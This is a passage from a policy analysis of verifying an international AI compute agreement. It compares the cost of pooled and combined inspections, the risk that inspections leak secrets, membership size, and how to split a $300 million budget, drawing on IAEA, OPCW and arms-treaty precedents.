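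This saving would only partly carry over to AI. Someone who steals spent fuel needs a separate plant to extract the plutonium, so if inspectors are confident that no such plant exists, they can safely check the fuel less often. If B were equally confident that A had no hidden data centers, it could relax its checks on whether chips had moved. But A could still train a prohibited model at its declared site, so B would have to keep checking what the chips there were being used for.

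### When two inspectorates do one job

Pooling can even make inspections more expensive. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) already had its own nuclear inspectors when the IAEA began applying safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two bodies negotiated a safeguards agreement in the early 1970s and also devised ways to inspect side by side, partly through joint teams. The IAEA later acknowledged that this took more inspection effort than it wanted and led to unnecessary duplication. Two plants that made fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium required 650 and 400 person-days of IAEA inspectors' time, and 650 person-days is about a year's work for three people.

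In 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed on common inspection methods, shared instruments, and a rule that one person should do one job. According to World Nuclear News' *Blanket EU nuclear safeguards deal*, this let the IAEA put more of its resources into parts of the world with weaker controls. The benefit was therefore better coverage elsewhere, not a smaller budget. The arrangement came roughly twenty years after the two bodies negotiated their agreement.

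A regional AI inspectorate could create the same problem. If European officials and a global agency both counted the chips at a French data center, member countries would pay for the same work twice. The global agency could instead repeat only a random sample of the European visits, but it would have to trust the European inspectors enough to accept the rest, and China might not trust them that much. Argentina and Brazil have a joint nuclear inspectorate too, and the IAEA still draws its own conclusions about both countries.

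### One visit for several rules

Countries can also save by combining tasks. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, merged several kinds of inspection into one visit. Baker suggests doing the same for AI chips. While inspectors are in a data center to confirm that selected chips are present, they can test those chips for tampering and look for undeclared ones in other rooms.

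Suppose the agreement has three such rules and 330 sites, each of which needs a yearly check under every rule. Separate visits would require 990 trips a year. An additional chemical weapons inspection costs an estimated €31,000 or so, and at that rate the trips would cost €31 million. If a combined visit took 50% longer than a single-purpose one and cost 50% more, 330 of them would cost €15 million. The saving is useful but is only about 5% of the total cost in the thirty-country example.

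Satellite images are even easier to pool. One image of a data center can reveal an undeclared extension, show whether the cooling equipment matches the declared power, and help inspectors plan a visit. The IAEA bought 1,768 commercial images in 2023 for its work worldwide, fewer than the 1,951 it bought in 2019. An AI agency could use each image to check compliance with every rule and share the findings with every member at almost no extra cost.

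However, combining tasks creates a security risk. An inspector who only counts chips learns little about how A trains its models, but one who also sees power readings, network diagrams and recomputation results could put them together and learn a great deal.

### Why more assurance can expose more

Daley thinks this problem can prevent an agreement even when the technology works. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have reassured both sides, but they would also have given each side a chance to spy. The two governments never agreed on a number. Later that year they signed a treaty that didn't ban underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections.

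Daley expects AI verification to create a loop. The inspected state fears what outsiders could infer from its records, so it releases fewer of them. That leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, which opponents of the agreement in the other country use to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks reveal more, so the inspected state becomes more fearful. Better AI tools could speed up the loop, since software that finds a prohibited training run can also extract secrets from innocuous data. For instance, a series of routine reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. A rival could also store the reports and analyze them years later with better software.

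Some designs strengthen B's checks without showing B more of A's secrets. The network taps and guarded clusters described earlier let B check A's work without receiving A's data. The gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* also removes information that A could hide in the timing of signals or in the parts of a message that control its delivery. When the system needs random numbers, both sides help generate them, so neither can choose the result.

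But the gateway mainly stops A from smuggling out the results of undeclared work. It wouldn't stop B from drawing conclusions from the reports it is allowed to see. Daley wants designers to measure how much each report reveals, including when an adversary combines it with other information, and to let the inspected state audit how inspectors handle its data. He points to recent work that reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but doubts that this is enough to protect a whole agreement against a hostile state. Whatever the design, governments would still have to decide how much remaining risk to accept. Daley's loop therefore seems avoidable for simple facts, such as whether a building is switched off, but much harder to avoid for the details of a training run.

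More members could make the loop better or worse. If every party inspects every host directly, A has to admit teams from 29 other countries. If each team had a 1% chance per year of leaking something important, the chance of at least one leak would be about 25% a year. With a shared agency, A could admit one team, which would tell the members only whether A had complied. Baker cites a 1998 history in which the IAEA found no substantiated case of its having disclosed confidential safeguards information since 1970. The IAEA was assessing itself, but the history does suggest that an agency with many members can keep secrets.

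### Slower decisions and weaker members

Large agreements are also slow to change. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons program in buildings next to ones they regularly visited. States responded with the Additional Protocol, whose text the IAEA's board approved in 1997. Each country had to ratify it, and by March 2024 it was in force in 142 states. According to NTI, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Saudi Arabia still hadn't brought it into force. The test ban treaty can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and Baker counted eight that had not.

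Baker found that the IAEA adopted new inspection technology much faster because a majority vote was enough. An AI agreement will need this flexibility, since a verification method could be out of date within two years. A and B can amend their treaty whenever both want to. In a thirty-member treaty that required unanimity, any member could block a change. If each member independently had a 95% chance of accepting a change, all thirty would accept it only 21% of the time.

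Members also differ in how capable their regulators are. Capable regulators can collect accurate declarations and spot mistakes before inspectors arrive, while a country without them may need years of training and help. The IAEA already runs a program to strengthen weak national systems. In the formula, a country without capable regulators has a high *g* even if it declares only one data center, and it may attract cheats, as the British ports did.

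### A small club or everyone

These problems make a small club of countries with large data centers more appealing, because it would have few members to consult and few national systems to support. The United States and China alone would cover about 82% of the world's AI compute. But the remaining 18% is about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, enough for 180 clusters like A's. Even if more hosts joined and coverage reached 98%, the remaining 2% would be enough for 20. Daley uses a bilateral agreement to explain his argument but says a real agreement would depend on other countries that host chips, cloud services and parts of distributed training runs.

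Developers could also move to countries outside the club, but verification costs alone probably wouldn't drive many of them out. Even taps deep inside A's site would cost at most about 1.5% of the site's value, and moving the chips abroad could easily cost more. The agreement's limits are a much stronger reason to leave, because a company barred from training its next model at home could gain a great deal by renting 20,000 chips in a country that never signed.

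Club members could respond by refusing to export chips to outsiders. Baker suggests that members coordinate their export controls, partly to protect their own industries from competitors who aren't bound by the rules. The club would then need countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment, as well as those with data centers. Taiwan has chip factories, the Netherlands makes lithography machines, and South Korea makes memory chips, though it had no major publicly known AI site in operation in 2025. A club that admitted countries only for their data centers could leave out the ones best able to keep chips away from non-members.

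Seeking universal membership would leave fewer places to go to avoid an AI agreement's rules, but some countries might still refuse to join. Almost every country belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Baker counts four that stayed out or left and built nuclear weapons. The countries most likely to refuse an AI agreement may likewise be the ones that most want to do what it prohibits.

Near-universal membership needn't be expensive if countries without AI data centers have lighter duties, as under the IAEA's Small Quantities Protocol. Suppose 190 countries join the agreement in the example, 32 of them host all 330 sites, and the other 158 each file only a short yearly declaration that costs $100,000 to process. The total would be about $363 million, $18 million more than with thirty countries. If all 190 cost the full $1 million each, the total would be $505 million.

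The example leaves out the search for hidden sites, which probably makes wide membership look worse than it is. B has to worry about a secret data center in a third country whether or not that country has signed. If the country has signed, inspectors may be able to visit a suspicious building and compare it with electricity records, whereas otherwise B has to rely on satellites and spies. A new member could therefore add $1 million to the agency's budget and still reduce the total cost of verification. That benefit disappears if the country files a declaration but never lets inspectors in, so even members with light duties should have to accept occasional visits.

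The parties could start with a club and expand it. Baker points out that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA's first safeguards, for example, covered only research and experimental reactors. Starting small would let A and B test taps and inspections before asking thirty governments to agree on the details. But they would need to include the main chip-making countries early, because if a non-member joins later, inspectors will have to find every new chip that reached it untracked.

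## Who pays for verification

The total cost of verification depends mostly on the number of sites and chips, as in the cost formula, but each country's share must be negotiated. Countries that agree on the total could still fail to agree on how to divide it. Nearly all countries, including those that contribute nothing, are safer if nobody secretly trains a prohibited model. But most inspections take place in a few countries, in buildings owned by a few companies. Those companies also bear costs outside any agency's budget, such as lost revenue while technicians install the monitoring equipment.

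### Free riders and low dikes

Paul Samuelson's *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954) describes goods that one person can enjoy without leaving less for anyone else. Samuelson warned that people have a selfish reason to understate how much they want such a good, because others may then pay for it. Economists now call this problem free riding. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) applied it to groups of different sizes.

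Suppose verification costs $300 million a year and is worth $20 million to each of thirty countries. All of them would gain by paying $10 million each. But each would do better if the other 29 paid, and none would pay the whole bill alone. Now suppose it is worth $400 million each to A and B and only $10 million to each of the others. Either A or B would pay for everything if it had to, so the other 28 can safely pay nothing. Olson expected small members of a group to exploit large ones in this way.

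Free riding mainly affects the work that benefits every country at once, such as research, shared analysis and the search for hidden data centers. Checks inside each member country raise a different problem, which Jack Hirshleifer described in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined a low-lying island where each landowner builds a dike along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so the island's protection is

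min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

where each *x* is the height of one owner's dike. Thorough inspections in 29 countries likewise do little good if a developer can train the prohibited model in the thirtieth.

Hirshleifer found free riding less tempting in this case, because a neighbor's high dike can't make up for your own low one. But that depends on the islanders caring about floods roughly equally. A country that earns money from foreign data centers and doesn't worry much about AI may be content with lax inspections. Beyond some point, A and B would get more protection by paying for that country's inspectors than by spending more at home.

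### Four ways to divide $300 million

Suppose country A has 72% of the world's AI compute and country B has 10%, like the United States and China, while 28 other countries share the remaining 18%. The 30 countries need $300 million a year for verification.

Countries could divide the bill according to national income, as most international agencies do. The IAEA starts from the percentages that countries pay toward the UN's regular budget and adjusts them for its slightly different membership. Its largest contributor has a base rate of 25%, and each of the 21 smallest has a base rate of 0.001%, which would be $3,000 of the $300 million.

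Since 2006, the IAEA has also been phasing out a discount that many poorer members received on their share of the safeguards budget. Only one group of members still gets a discount in 2026, paying 88% of its normal rate, and 32 other members make up the difference. For a country with a UN rate of 0.1%, the discount cuts a safeguards bill of €166,000 by about €20,000. It should end in 2032 under the IAEA's timetable.

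The United States and China together account for 45% of the IAEA's budget, according to The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). If A and B paid the same shares, A would owe $75 million, B $60 million and the other 28 an average of $5.9 million each. Many of the 28 would object to paying more than half the cost when they have less than a fifth of the compute. In such a small group, A and B would probably have to pay somewhat more, though a ceiling of 25% each would limit their total to $150 million.

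Another option is to charge the country being inspected. Under *Article IV* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country that has to destroy chemical weapons also pays for verifying their storage and destruction, unless the OPCW's Executive Council decides otherwise. If two countries already check each other well enough, the council can limit OPCW inspections to whatever those checks don't cover, and all members then share the cost of the inspections according to the UN scale of assessments.

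If A and B adopted this rule and split the cost in proportion to compute, A would pay $216 million, B $30 million and the others an average of $1.9 million each. A would object most. A country with chemical weapons can stop paying for inspections by destroying the weapons, but A would keep paying because it wants to keep its data centers running.

Charging by site could also encourage owners to hide small clusters. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. If inspecting them cost the owner $500,000 a year, as the earlier example assumed for an average site, the owner would have a strong reason not to declare them. The same charge would hardly matter for A's 20,000-chip cluster.

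A and B could instead each pay for their own inspectors. Under START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, the inspecting side paid for certain goods and services, according to the US State Department's *Annex 14 Settlement of Accounts* (2002). This rule still needs some bookkeeping. The two governments followed agreed procedures to settle what they owed, and the annex even covers the tapes used to copy data from missile tests. The negotiators also exchanged policy statements on reimbursement, listed in FAS's *JCIC Correspondence*.

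If A and B each paid for their own inspectors, B would pay much more, because A has about seven times as much compute to inspect. If costs rose in proportion to compute and the two spent $300 million between them, B would pay $263 million and A $37 million. B would surely object, since this arrangement seems fair when both sides have similar arsenals. The other 28 countries would pay nothing, but they would have to trust the results A and B reported.

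The last option is to charge the companies. The international fund that compensates victims of oil tanker spills already does this, collecting contributions directly from companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea. A fee on AI chips of about $15 a year per H100-equivalent would raise $300 million. The owner of A's cluster would pay $300,000, or 0.06% of the cluster's estimated revenue. The five American companies that hold 71% of the world's AI compute would pay about $213 million between them.

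A fixed fee per unit would raise more money as compute grew. If compute grew 3.3-fold, a $15 fee would raise almost $1 billion the following year, which would help cover costs that grow with compute, such as recomputation. The companies can easily afford it, but A's government might refuse to let an international agency tax them, or might want control over how the agency spends the money. The agency would also have to collect from B's companies, some of which may not publish how many chips they own.

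| Payment rule | A | B | Other 28 together | Average for each of the 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National income | $75 million | $60 million | $165 million | $5.9 million |
| Inspected country pays | $216 million | $30 million | $54 million | $1.9 million |
| Each side pays its own inspectors | $37 million | $263 million | nothing | nothing |
| Fee on chips in each country, paid by companies | $216 million | $30 million | $54 million | $1.9 million |

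The parties could combine these rules by splitting half the budget according to national income, to cover shared work, and charging the other half to host countries according to their compute. A would then pay about $146 million, B $45 million and the others $3.9 million each. This seems easier to defend than any single rule, because all the members pay for the work they share and the large hosts pay for most of the extra work they create.

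The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would use a version of the UN scale, with a minimum and maximum set by its executive council. Every member would have one vote in the conference that adopts the budget. In a group of thirty, A and B could therefore pay almost half the bill but have only two votes, which gives them a reason to insist on a veto over spending.

### When large contributors don't pay

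Agreeing on a rule for who pays doesn't guarantee that the money arrives. Deutsch's *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million yearly budget, largely because of unpaid American dues. An outside expert quoted in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) said the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution by October. The remaining €13.6 million would be about two-thirds of the roughly €20 million shortfall reported in TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026).

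The OPCW had already used up an €8 million reserve. Its director-general told every division to pause operational work from December 1 and revise its plans for 2027. She warned that planned operations would stop from January 1 if the overdue money didn't arrive soon, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026). The 241 industry inspections planned for 2027 are therefore in doubt.

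The pause came when inspectors and the new Syrian authorities had found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons and were preparing to destroy them. The Times of Israel reports that the pause included deployments to Syria partly funded by voluntary contributions, so donations don't fully protect an inspectorate from unpaid dues. The IAEA depends on donations even more. VCDNP reports that the agency's proposed regular budget for 2024–2025 made up only 57% of the funds it expected.

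Late payments caused similar trouble at the IAEA, which reported "unprecedented liquidity challenges" in 2023. The EU (2025) responded to another warning in November 2025 by urging all members to pay on time. According to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), in June 2026 the agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August, and more than half its members hadn't paid that year's dues. Dues are normally payable by the start of January or within thirty days of the agency's request, whichever is later.

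The IAEA didn't shut down in August. The Korea Times reported in September that inspections were continuing, though the agency's finances were still in crisis. The biggest gap in nuclear inspections in 2026 was in Iran, and it arose because the IAEA had lost access, not because it was short of money. The evidence that unpaid dues reduce inspections is therefore stronger for the OPCW than for the IAEA.

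Penalties for late payment are weak. IAEA members can lose their vote once they are more than two years behind, according to The Korea Times. The largest contributor, which owes 25% of the budget, could fall roughly €200 million behind before that happened. A government may also fail to pay for an agency it approves of. Stricker (2026) notes in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department had described two such agencies as directly advancing American security.

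A member can also leave. In January 2026 President Trump ended American support for 66 international bodies, according to the Associated Press's *UN says the US has ‘legal obligation’ to fund agencies* (2026). One of them was the International Renewable Energy Agency, which does no weapons inspections. Unpaid American dues had already left its operating budget 22% short, and it stopped hiring senior staff and filled the gaps with interns and junior employees, according to a source cited in Semafor's *Trump dents budget of Abu Dhabi-based renewable energy agency* (2026). A similar hiring freeze would badly hurt an AI inspectorate because its specialists would be hard to replace.

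In the $300 million example, A's $75 million share under the income rule would pay for 91 days of the agency's work. A reserve as large as the OPCW's, relative to budget, would cover 35 of those days. A could therefore stop inspections for about eight weeks by withholding its dues, and its cluster needs only six days at full speed to reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If A owed $216 million as the main inspected country, it could stop inspections for more than seven months.

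Charging the largest host the most therefore gives it the most power over its inspectors. The parties could reduce that power by requiring each large contributor to deposit a year's dues in advance and treating nonpayment as a violation. A deposit of $75 million or even $216 million is small compared with the value of A's AI industry. Other members would still have to decide what to do if A refused to refill the deposit.

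### What countries with few chips could get in return

The 28 smaller hosts need a reason to join, especially if membership costs them millions of dollars a year. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It offers them access to chips. Only members could own or operate AI hardware that might lead to a dangerous system if nobody supervised it. The draft cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent because that treaty's preamble affirms that all members should share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology.

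Permission to buy chips matters a great deal to a country that can't make its own, and granting it costs the other members almost nothing. It also puts chips in places inspectors can visit. But the threat of withholding permission works only if nearly all chip-making countries enforce it, and excluded governments may see it as an attempt by rich countries to keep AI for themselves. A rich country that was cut off might also start making its own chips outside the agreement.

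Giving countries chips would be a stronger but riskier inducement. At the draft treaty's price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, a thousand chips for each of the 28 countries would cost $875 million, almost three times the yearly verification budget. It would also create 28 more clusters to inspect, which together would hold more chips than A's. A country could accept the chips, then leave the agreement and keep them. The draft treaty notes that North Korea acquired nuclear weapons after signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

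Offering computing time in data centers that inspectors already monitor would be safer. Researchers in the 28 countries could use the chips over the internet, and the host could cut off a country that left. Some governments would dislike relying on a foreign host, particularly for sensitive data. Using hosts in several countries would ease that worry without handing over any hardware.

Members could also receive the inspectors' findings, which cost little to share and which most small countries could never produce themselves. Withholding the findings from countries that don't pay would reduce free riding, although those countries would still benefit from any violation the inspectors prevented. Under the draft treaty, however, the agency would keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation, and would then give every member enough evidence to judge the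 case. That protects A's secrets, but in a year without violations a small country would receive little more than reassurance. If there were a violation, the agency would probably want to tell non-members too, because it would need their help to respond.

A and B may get the best value by helping other countries do the verification work itself. The draft would require each member to find all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and move them into declared facilities within 120 days, which could be harder for a small government than paying its dues. It would also allow voluntary contributions for training and other support. Giving each of the other 28 countries $1 million a year for inspectors and record-keeping would cost A and B $28 million, less than a tenth of the budget. They would have to make sure the money went to people who checked the data centers, since a poorly run national office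 could accept the grant and still be the weakest point in the system.
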